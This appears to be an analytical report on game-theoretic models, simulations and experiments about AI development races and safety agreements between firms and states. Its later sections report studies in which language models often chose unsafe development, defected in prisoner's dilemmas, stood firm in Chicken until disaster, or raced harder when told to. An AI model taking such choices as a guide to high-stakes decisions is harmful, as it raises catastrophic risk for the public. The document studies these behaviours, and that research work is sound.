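Under an agreement on capability thresholds, a developer that reports reaching a tier tells its rivals how far it has got. If the leading developers are nearly level and the race is decisive, that report could increase the temptation to defect. But signatories need evidence of one another's safeguards to be confident that everyone is complying. They could gain that confidence while revealing less by letting an auditor see the capability results and tell the other signatories only whether each developer has complied. This would change little for models already on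 sale, because rivals can test those themselves.

### A leader and a laggard

Developers may face different temptations when one is far ahead of another. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study a moratorium on superintelligence between two states, one of which may be ahead. In their model, a state that races is more likely to win, but its win carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. A safe win has a value of 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states.

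The formulas produce three ranges of C when the states are level, the winner takes everything, and the stronger side usually wins. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by doing what the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2.

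Suppose one state has a lead that would give it an 88 percent chance of winning if both followed the same policy. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard races until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused. At C = 2, assuring the laggard that the leader will pause would not change its decision, and only the laggard would need a penalty or a reward.

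*The IAEA Solution* analyses one such reward, also for states. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about laggards. In its model, a laggard that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

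In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that "pauses" can still win the race to superintelligence. Pausing is therefore closer to careful development than to a moratorium, which makes the model more relevant to safety tiers than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because expert warnings, polls and government action show growing concern. That evidence shows that people worry about AI, but it doesn't show that any government puts C above the level at which it would stop racing.

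### Can shared safety research make compliance dominant?

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models players, including states and companies, that share research in a pool that becomes more valuable as more of them contribute. Young proposes that members of a consortium also share model weights, register training plans in advance and lose access to the pool if they cheat, and argues that under these rules mutual cooperation "dominates defection".

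The theorem behind this claim states only that, under certain conditions, cooperation by everyone is an equilibrium in repeated play, where players can punish a breach later. Cooperation is then the best choice only if the others cooperate too. Young's proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a result for players who can see every breach, but audits in the model catch only 80 percent of the defections they examine.

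In the table of two developers, suppose that two compliant developers each gain g from pooling their safety research, and that a defector gains nothing from the pool. With X = 2, complying when the rival also complies is worth 5 + g, which is more than the 6 from defecting if g is above 1. If the rival defects, there is nobody to share with, so complying still brings 0 and defecting brings 3. Pooling with g above 1 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which Young calls a "coordination game" elsewhere in the paper.

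Even this requires that defectors be excluded. In Young's payoff formula, everyone benefits from the shared knowledge, and those who share get only a small bonus. If a defector also receives g, it cancels out of the comparison between cooperating and defecting, and the prisoner's dilemma remains.

The formula also leaves out the main reason to keep research secret, which is that rivals could use what is shared, such as model weights, to catch up. It assumes that sharing speeds up a player's own progress and that the pool does not help rivals build more capable systems. Sharing the weights of a dangerous model would also spread the capability that the tiers are supposed to contain. Signatories would do better to pool tests and safeguards, and to give access only to members that comply.

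## How repeated interaction changes the incentive

Developers choose whether to keep the agreement with every model they train, so a signatory considering a breach has to weigh what it would gain before the others notice against what it would lose afterwards.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

In each period, a developer gets a payoff of R if everyone complies, T if it alone defects, and P if everyone defects, with T > R > P. It values a payoff one period later at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is below 1. The others need k periods (the detection lag) to discover a breach and respond, and after that everyone defects for good.

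Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting brings T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

[T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. If δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.53 for a lag of six periods and 0.48 for a lag of seven, so the agreement holds only if the lag is six periods or less. At the same δ, the prisoner's dilemma in the one-decision table (T = 6, R = 5, P = 3) would hold with a lag of ten.

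The six periods that rivals have to catch a breach are six years if a developer discounts by 10 percent a year, and six months if it discounts by 10 percent a month. No ordinary interest rate is as high as 10 percent a month, but a developer may still discount heavily if it expects the competition to end soon. If δ = 0.9 and each period also brings a 10 percent chance that the competition ends whatever anyone does, the effective weight is 0.81 and the longest tolerable lag falls to three periods.

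The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to defectors in a prisoner's dilemma. It is also drastic, since one breach ends cooperation forever. A temporary punishment can be enough if rivals detect the breach quickly. In the example with δ = 0.9, two periods of mutual defection deter a breach that is detected after one period. The punishment has to last five periods if detection takes three, and 21 if it takes six.

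Even when the condition holds, compliance depends on trust, as in a stag hunt, because a developer that expects the others to defect in every period will do the same.

### A race that one side can win for good

Punishment needs a later period in which rivals can still hurt the defector. Suppose that a hidden breach has a probability w of giving the defector a permanent lead, after which it gets T forever whatever the others do. Otherwise the others respond as before. The condition becomes

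(1 − w)δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs, the agreement fails if w is above 6 percent when the lag is six periods, above 31 percent when it is three, and above 44 percent when it is one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an extreme case in which two governments each decide whether to pause or advance their AI programmes. If one government discovers the other's breakout too late, nobody can stop or punish it. Without monitoring, the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

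It is disputed whether a race to build advanced AI has a finish line of this kind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the losers. But compliance depends on the developer's own estimate of w. A company that expects its models to start building their successors within months may estimate w to be high enough that it breaks the agreement, even if that estimate is wrong.

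### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In this model, the payoffs T, R and P stay the same however capable AI becomes, which is implausible in a race where both profits and danger grow. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let profits and danger change over time.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), knowing what the other has done so far. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

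Let D be the frontier's distance above the safety threshold. When D is zero or negative, there is no risk. When D is positive, both firms face a disaster with hazard rate λ(D), which may jump as the frontier crosses the threshold and never falls as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger continues during a pause until safety catches up, because the existing models are still above the threshold.

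Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where α > β > 0.

With time measured in years, racing adds α to a firm's own profit growth rate and subtracts β from its rival's. When both race, both firms' profits grow at α − β. The firms pay nothing for development and discount future profits at a rate r, which must be above α − β to keep total discounted profits finite.

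### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh compare two profiles, which are complete plans for what both firms would do in every situation. In the racing profile, both go at full speed always. The pacing profile depends on where the firms stand:

- If they are level and below the safety threshold, both race up to it.
- If they are level and on the threshold, both advance at speed g and stay on it.
- If they are level and somewhat above it, both pause until safety catches up.
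- If they are level and far above it, both race, because waiting would cost too much.
- If one is ahead, the follower races to catch up. The leader may race for a while and then pause until either safety or the follower reaches it.

A leader that starts too far above the threshold never pauses, even under the pacing profile. Two firms that could have kept to a safe pace from the start may therefore be unable to return to one later, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous to be worthwhile for either.

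### Pacing and racing at a constant hazard

The simplest case has a hazard that jumps to a constant λ as soon as the frontier passes the safety threshold. Let the firms start level with each other and on the threshold. Relative to current yearly profit, the two outcomes are worth

- joint pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)];
- joint racing: 1/[r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

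The right side is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing, and λ is the hazard they accept to get it. The discount rate cancels out. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, pacing is the better choice once the hazard is at least 0.05 a year. A hazard of 0.05 a year means a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years.

This calculation compares joint payoffs, so it shows which outcome the two firms prefer but not whether either would stick to it. It therefore does not by itself give an equilibrium cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs separately, by checking whether a firm could gain by changing its plan alone.

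The lower cutoff has the same value, (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that starts racing when the two are level sets the frontier itself, so it runs the same risk whatever its rival does, and it earns at least as much as it would if both raced. Either firm will therefore stop pacing if joint racing is worth more than pacing. If joint racing is worth less, neither firm has a reason to stop pacing, because its rival would see the acceleration and match it before the first firm built a lead.

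The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from the case of a firm that is ahead, is on the safety threshold, and faces a rival that will race no matter what. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard λ for as long as it stays ahead. If λ is larger than (1 − g)α, the leader does better by slowing down, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | With g = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 | Which profiles are equilibria |
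|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Below 0.05 a year | Racing only |
| **Between the cutoffs** | 0.05 to 0.15 a year | Racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Above 0.15 a year | Pacing only |

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's plan depends only on the current positions and is the best reply from every position. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the more often the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

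In the paper's example, one firm is on the safety threshold, slightly ahead of the other, and the hazard lies between the cutoffs. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, relative to its current profit. Slowing down until the follower catches up is worth only 0.340 if the follower then races on, but the paper's formula gives 0.370 if the follower then paces as well. The leader's better choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do. In this range an agreement may help even without a penalty, by convincing the leader that the follower will return its restraint.

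Below the lower cutoff, reassurance does not help, even at some risks that most people would find appalling. At a hazard of 0.04 a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 33 percent, and both firms would still rather race than pace.

When the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value. Greater danger, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favour pacing. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. But if the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

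### What threats can and cannot add

Markov plans do not depend on the past, so they cannot include the kind of punishment used in the detection-lag condition. Fudenberg and Koh also study plans that depend on the whole history. The simplest is to pace until somebody departs from the safe path and then race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the lower cutoff stays the same. A harsher threat would not lower the cutoff, because mutual racing already gives each firm its worst equilibrium payoff. Below the cutoff, permanent pacing would need an incentive from outside the race, such as a fine.

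The paper also shows that when firms start level on the safety threshold, low risk can rule out every equilibrium except a permanent race. This also requires r plus the effective hazard to be greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, that is 1.3 a year, so the theorem applies only if firms value a dollar of profit next year at less than 30 cents today. It does not settle whether more patient firms could manage some partial restraint below the lower cutoff.

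Another theorem sets an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, across all equilibria. A firm can always pause and let its rival take the lead. The rival then has its own profits to protect, and by avoiding disaster it also protects the firm that paused, so each firm is guaranteed a minimum payoff. A very dangerous path would destroy so much expected profit that at least one firm would get less than its minimum, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that r is above α, that g is above one half, and that the firms start level on the safety threshold.

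The ceiling is of little use in the first two ranges of the table, because racing is itself an equilibrium there and a ceiling that covers all equilibria cannot be lower than the risk from racing. It can rule anything out only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

The firms can also keep an agreement under which the risk of disaster continues. Between the cutoffs, with a constant hazard and r + λ below α, both can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing.

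### When internal models stay hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Real developers keep models in-house for a time, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap, because both are already at top speed. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough for joint pacing. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, joint pacing is possible at any lag. In between, where the hazard stays below the upper cutoff at every distance, there is a longest tolerable lag L*, at which racing in secret is worth exactly as much as pacing. With a constant hazard,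 it works out as

L* = (1/a) × ln{p(1 − g)β / [b((1 − g)α − λ)]},

where a = r + λ − α + gβ, b = r + λ − α + β and p = r − g(α − β). For the values in the table above and r = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Hazard a year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| **0.05** | None |
| **0.06** | 8 months |
| **0.08** | 2.2 years |
| **0.10** | 4.1 years |
| **0.15 or more** | Any |

The longer lags are as long as they are because profits in this example respond slowly to capability. If α, β, r and λ were all ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long, and the 8 months would shrink to about 25 days. The exact lags are less useful than the table's overall pattern, which is that an agreement only just worth keeping will break down if violations can stay secret for long.

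Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators. In the single-decision race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, however, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Teams in that race cannot respond to a rival's later moves, so they can use information only to judge how close the contest is. In a repeated race, a firm can also use information to respond to a breach before the rival gains a lasting lead.

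The lag model omits two effects that an AI model can have before it is deployed. An internal prototype can cause a disaster before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests, which makes secret racing more dangerous for the firm that does it. Leaving out this danger makes hidden breaches look more attractive than they are. A prototype can also help to build its successor, in which case the secret lead grows faster than (1 − g)L and the lag model understates the benefit of a hidden breach.

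### When stopping is final

Pacing assumes that a firm can speed up again if its rival cheats. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that each develop at full speed until they stop, and that cannot restart after stopping. The hazard comes from development and disappears once both have stopped. Each firm would like both to stop, but dislikes stopping first.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from further development, the race ends at a finite point. The firms take development at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm would if it kept assuming that its rival had stopped at its current level.

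With imperfect monitoring, a rival notices a stop only after a random delay that averages 1/ω years. With a constant hazard λ above α, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if

ω ≤ rα/(λ − α + β).

For r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the right side is 1/15, so the average delay would have to be at least 15 years. An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* proves that if monitoring is any faster, every equilibrium ends in a stop. The firms may still go too far, because each waits for the other to stop first, but with fast monitoring the expected overshoot is of the same order as the average delay.

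A 15-year delay is hardly a realistic obstacle, but the hazard in the example is also extreme, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Lowering λ to 0.6 shortens the critical delay to seven years.

Distrust does more damage in this model than slow monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. If trust is intermediate, firms willing to stop do so at once in one equilibrium, and nobody ever stops in another. If trust is high enough, a permanent race between two willing firms becomes unlikely, and its maximum probability falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing.

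Faster detection can make matters worse here. In an example with the same values and λ = 1, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes longer than 2.3 years on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. Below seven months, stopping first is worthwhile, and a race that is certain to end in disaster is no longer an equilibrium.

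The middle range of news speeds is worse because, when news travels quickly, a firm loses little by continuing to develop until its rival has proved that it stopped. If both firms wait for that proof, neither stops. Much quicker news solves the problem because the firm that stops first is exposed only briefly before a willing rival follows.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can resume at any time, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain. This is a reason to prefer tiers that slow developers down but leave their teams and computing power intact, so that a signatory can change course if it is the only one still complying.

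### What the model of pacing leaves out

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has only two firms. In their own model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

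*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three labs that compete for a prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In one case, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a common rule for all three labs reduces it to 5.8 percent. In another, the rule reduces it from 25 percent to 3.8 percent. The 75 and 25 percent figures are assumptions, so the results show how much coordination could achieve at a given level of danger, but not how dangerous the race is. The contest for the prize explains most of the difference between racing and the common rule in the 75 percent case, but 44 percent on average in the 25 percent case, where more of it comes from each lab's disregard for the harm that its risk does to others.

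The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about both. If each developer applied the lower cutoff to its own estimate, a developer that estimated the hazard at 0.03 a year would race even if its rival estimated it at 0.10, as in the unilateralist's curse.

The model fixes safety progress at g, however much the firms spend. If spending could raise g, more spending would lower both cutoffs and make pacing easier to sustain. But each firm would also benefit from its rival's safety research without paying for it, so both might spend too little. The model leaves out this problem, as well as rules that require firms to put a minimum share of their spending into safety.

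Neither firm can win permanently, either. A lead can last, but the firm behind keeps earning and can keep racing. If a large enough lead shut the rival out, a hidden breach would be worth more, and the longest tolerable lag would be shorter than the formula gives.

Finally, the firms have no contract, auditor or fine, so the only punishment is a return to racing. A written agreement could add a penalty where that threat is too weak. In the example with r = 0.2 and a hazard of 0.03, racing is worth 7.7 times a firm's current yearly profit and pacing is worth 6.7 times. A fine of slightly more than one year's profit would therefore deter a breach that the rival saw at once.

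## Simulations and experiments on racing and safety

The models of single and repeated decisions assume that each developer chooses its best response to the others. Researchers have also simulated players who copy whoever is doing well, and have had people and language models play out a race. Much of this work uses one game, which The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors developed.

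### An idealised AI race

Two teams race to complete a technology. In each round, a team chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. Safe work costs the team 1 unit and moves it one step forward, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it s steps, usually 1.5. Each round, the teams also split 4 units of income in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes a large prize, and teams that tie share it. A winner that was unsafe in every round has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned.

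In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) set the prize at 10,000 units and the race length at about 100 safe rounds, so the prize matters far more than the income from each round. The table omits that income and shows the prize earned per round, in hundreds of units. Unsafe teams finish sooner, so they earn more per round if no disaster happens.

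| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 1.5(1 − p) | 0.75(1 − p) |

Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1/3. But a team gains by being unsafe against a safe rival if p is below 2/3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3, it is a stag hunt.

In an evolutionary simulation, a population of players begins with each following a fixed strategy and playing the game against others. Players tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally switch strategies at random, and researchers record the share of time each strategy prevails.

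If a team meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often, safe play earns more when 0.5 > 2.25(1 − p), or p is above 78 percent. In simulations with 100 players, safe play becomes the norm only above roughly that level. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more if all played safe. For other speeds s, the lower limit is 1 − 1/s and the upper limit is 1 − 1/(3s).

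Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, a common remedy in repeated games, does not help here. An unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, and the copier can then match its speed but never catch up.

### When penalties and rewards help

Han and colleagues add a strategy in which a developer acts safely and punishes an unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slows the developer somewhat. A real developer might slow a rival by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research.

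Strong punishment works in the simulation even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. If both lose 1.5 steps a round, neither finishes, and punishers have the advantage over unsafe players whenever p is above 33 percent. If both lose 1 step a round, the punisher stops and the unsafe player continues at a third of its former speed. The punisher then has the advantage when p is above about 60 percent.

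Unsafe play can still return. While everyone plays safe, players who never punish earn as much as those who would, so they can gradually replace the punishers. Unsafe players can then exploit the players who never punish.

Punishment can also make teams too cautious. If a punisher gives up 0.3 steps a round to slow its rival by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the unsafe rival at 0.5, so the safe player wins the race. Safe play can then spread even when p is below 33 percent and both teams would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but they count only the teams' own earnings. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, safe play could be better for society at much lower levels of p.

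Rewards avoid this problem. A rewarding player gives up some speed to make another safe player faster, which helps only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 steps and the recipient gains 3, rewarders have the advantage over unsafe players above 44 percent. But safe players who accept rewards but give none always do better than rewarders, so rewarders stay rare. Punishment usually reduced unsafe play at least as much.

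Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is known to be high. But for developers who want to control the pace of AI development, a reward that speeds up careful companies would partly defeat the purpose. Rewards such as money or access to safety tools would suit that goal better, but the simulation does not cover them.

### Punishing only broken promises

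*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which players first decide whether to promise to be safe in every round. The promise takes effect only if both make it. A player who refuses can race without penalty, but one who promises and then plays unsafe loses speed. Either the other player imposes this penalty, which also sets that player back, or an outside institution does.

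This option avoided over-regulation at low risk in the simulation, because players could refuse to promise. In the middle range of risk, where safety is better for both players but unsafe play normally spreads, it also produced much more safe play than punishment alone.

The payoffs help explain the second result. Players willing to make the promise will race against anyone who refuses. A refuser therefore gets 0.75(1 − p) instead of the 1.5(1 − p) it could get against a safe rival. When p is above 1/3, the refuser gets less than the 0.5 it would get by promising and keeping its word. The main remaining temptation is to promise and then cheat, which the penalty is meant to deter. But retaliation against refusers cannot be the whole explanation, because safety outcomes were similar in a version where willing players stayed safe even without an agreement.

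If players have to punish each other, some will keep their own promise but leave the punishing to others. Having an institution do the punishing removes that problem. In both versions, the punisher can tell when a promise has been broken, which is harder to do in practice.

An agreement on safety tiers would work in much the same way, since it can penalise only signatories. Not penalising those who refuse to sign does little harm in this game because their disasters hurt only themselves, but a frontier developer that refused could also harm the signatories and the public.

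### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of the race online. Of the 471 participants they recruited, 340 completed it. Each participant played a company with one rival and could see both companies' past choices, progress and risk.

Each player earned 1 unit from a round in which both were safe, and 2 units if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The experiment compared maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. A winner's chance of losing everything was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of that player's choices that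 were unsafe.

If both players make the same choice throughout, they tie and get 50 units each from the prize. Adding the income from nine rounds gives

- both always safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59;
- both always unsafe: (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p).

Mutual safety therefore pays more when 59 > 68(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 59/68 ≈ 13 percent.

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players can expect 61.2 units each, slightly more than two safe players. The unsafe players' expected payoff falls to 27.2 units each at 60 percent and 6.8 at 90 percent.

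One player can still gain by departing from mutual safety. A player who is unsafe once in a nine-round race against an always-safe rival wins by half a step. With p = 90 percent, the winner has a 10 percent chance of losing everything and an expected payoff of 0.9 × (100 + 2.4 + 8) = 99.4 units. The game makes a tiny lead very valuable, which exaggerates the temptation to be unsafe unless a real race is also close to winner-takes-all.

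### Did falling behind make people less safe?

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that participants' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

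In the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent. That difference may be partly because different people took part: South Africans made up 69 percent of the analysed participants in the 10 percent group and 23 percent in the 60 percent group. With controls for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments were not statistically significant.

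The clearest other pattern was that participants responded to their rival's last move. For a participant who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. An unsafe move by the rival would therefore raise an even chance of choosing unsafe development to 65 percent. In a different regression, which allowed each pair its own baseline, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of that drop is expected, because players who imitate each other also become alike.

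The finding in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had chosen safely on their last move, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each participant's first choice (p = 0.113). The estimate was reversed for participants who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, with those who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

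The researchers' own simulation matched these choices poorly at its main setting. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Humans Are More Diverse* and obtained unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 percent for the three levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by making players respond only weakly to payoffs and try random strategies more often. With that much noise, almost any payoffs would produce a mixture of safe and unsafe play, so the closer fit is weak evidence for the simulation.

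### From participants to companies

A participant could win £2, knew the exact risk, and had two minutes to decide alone. A developer's managers have far more at stake but do not know the risk. They also answer to boards, lawyers and investors, some of whom may want more caution and others more speed. The experiment cannot show which influence would be stronger.

Its penalty for carelessness was also unusually harsh on the careless player. Suppose a setback cost a winner only a fraction f of its earnings and other people bore the rest of the harm. Two unsafe players would then expect 68(1 − fp) each, and mutual safety would pay only if

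p > 0.132/f.

If a setback cost half the winner's earnings, the break-even risk would double to 26 percent. If it cost a tenth, both would earn more by being unsafe even if a setback were certain, because their expected earnings would still be 68 × 0.9 = 61.2. Companies that can pass most of the harm to others may therefore be less careful than the participants, unless liability makes them bear more of the loss.

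Every participant had a rival, so the study does not compare people who race with people who develop a technology alone, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. Participants also could not talk to each other or sign anything. Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment on common commitments is more informative about how an agreement might change behaviour, although its participants did not compete for a prize.

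The tendency to answer one unsafe move with another is the result that could most plausibly apply to companies, because people also often copy their opponents in other repeated games. If managers do the same, one visible breach could lead other signatories to break the agreement too, even when retaliating is not in their interest. The effect could be much stronger or weaker among companies.

### Language models in the same race

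Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. The share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. The share for people was 56 percent, closest to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent.

Similar averages can come from different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was high. Two identical players would maximise their earnings by playing this way. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

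The researchers also ran races with three to five players. The prize and the 4 units of income per round stay the same, so each player's share shrinks, but a safe player still pays 1 unit per round. With n players and nine rounds, the expected payoffs are

- all safe: 136/n − 9;
- all unsafe: (1 − p) × 136/n.

Universal safety yields a higher payoff only if the risk, p, is above 9n/136, where n is the number of players. This break-even risk rises from 13 percent with two players to 33 percent with five, so more competitors would make safety harder to sustain, even before accounting for cheating.

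The models did not show a steady trend of this kind. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Pham and colleagues tested only these two models in larger groups, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive had the highest of six levels of appetite for risk, rather than the lowest, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company let an AI model make such decisions, the model's instructions could matter more than the payoffs.

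It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The seven may have done better, but an unsafe choice by any of them could still have come from misunderstanding the game.

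### Language models in conflict and cooperation

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival country will do. Each story has the structure of a standard game, and each model again played against itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of cases.

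The table gives that share for four of the models and the average of all 15.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98% | 70% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |
| **Average of 15** | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the stag hunt, which was the closest match to what game theory predicts for self-interested players who trust each other. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt.

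The wording had a large effect here too. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. The results therefore depend on how a dangerous situation is described as well as on its incentives.

Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that they could use arrangements such as contracts, penalties or a trusted mediator. Without these arrangements, the six models had reached the best outcome 62 percent of the time across all the games. Contracts raised that rate by 3 percentage points and a mediator raised it by 31. But a mediator recommends an action to each player, and in a prisoner's dilemma a player still does better by defecting than by following the advice. The models may have followed it simply because they were told to, and companies might not do the same.

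In the game of Chicken, each player wants to stand firm if the other gives way, but both suffer badly if neither does. Contracts raised the share of these games that ended in disaster from 6 percent to 38 percent, and messages raised it to 26 percent. Models often stood firm when told that the other side would give way. A contract that bound both players would have prevented this, so the result is better evidence about announcing restraint than about enforcing it. Reassurance can help in a stag hunt, but it gives a developer more reason to race when the situation resembles Chicken.

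## Conditional promises, escape clauses and developers outside the agreement

A developer that holds back alone may only help its rivals get ahead, so developers often make their restraint depend on what others do. Some promise to add safeguards or slow down if others do the same. Others adopt safeguards now but reserve the right to loosen them if a rival's are weaker.

When developers cannot tell what their rivals are doing, a promise to tighten safeguards once others slow down has no effect, so everyone keeps racing. However, a developer that may loosen its safeguards only after proving that a rival's are weaker may have to keep them in place.

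### A promise to slow down if others do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) contains the clearest promise to tighten. The company wrote that if systems existed for checking other developers' conduct, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. A company about to sell shares has reason to look responsible, but also reason not to offer to stop making its main product.

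The statement falls well short of a commitment. The word "expect" binds nobody, the checking systems do not exist, and Anthropic does not list the developers it considers near the frontier. According to Anthropic, a credible pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. They would also need rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

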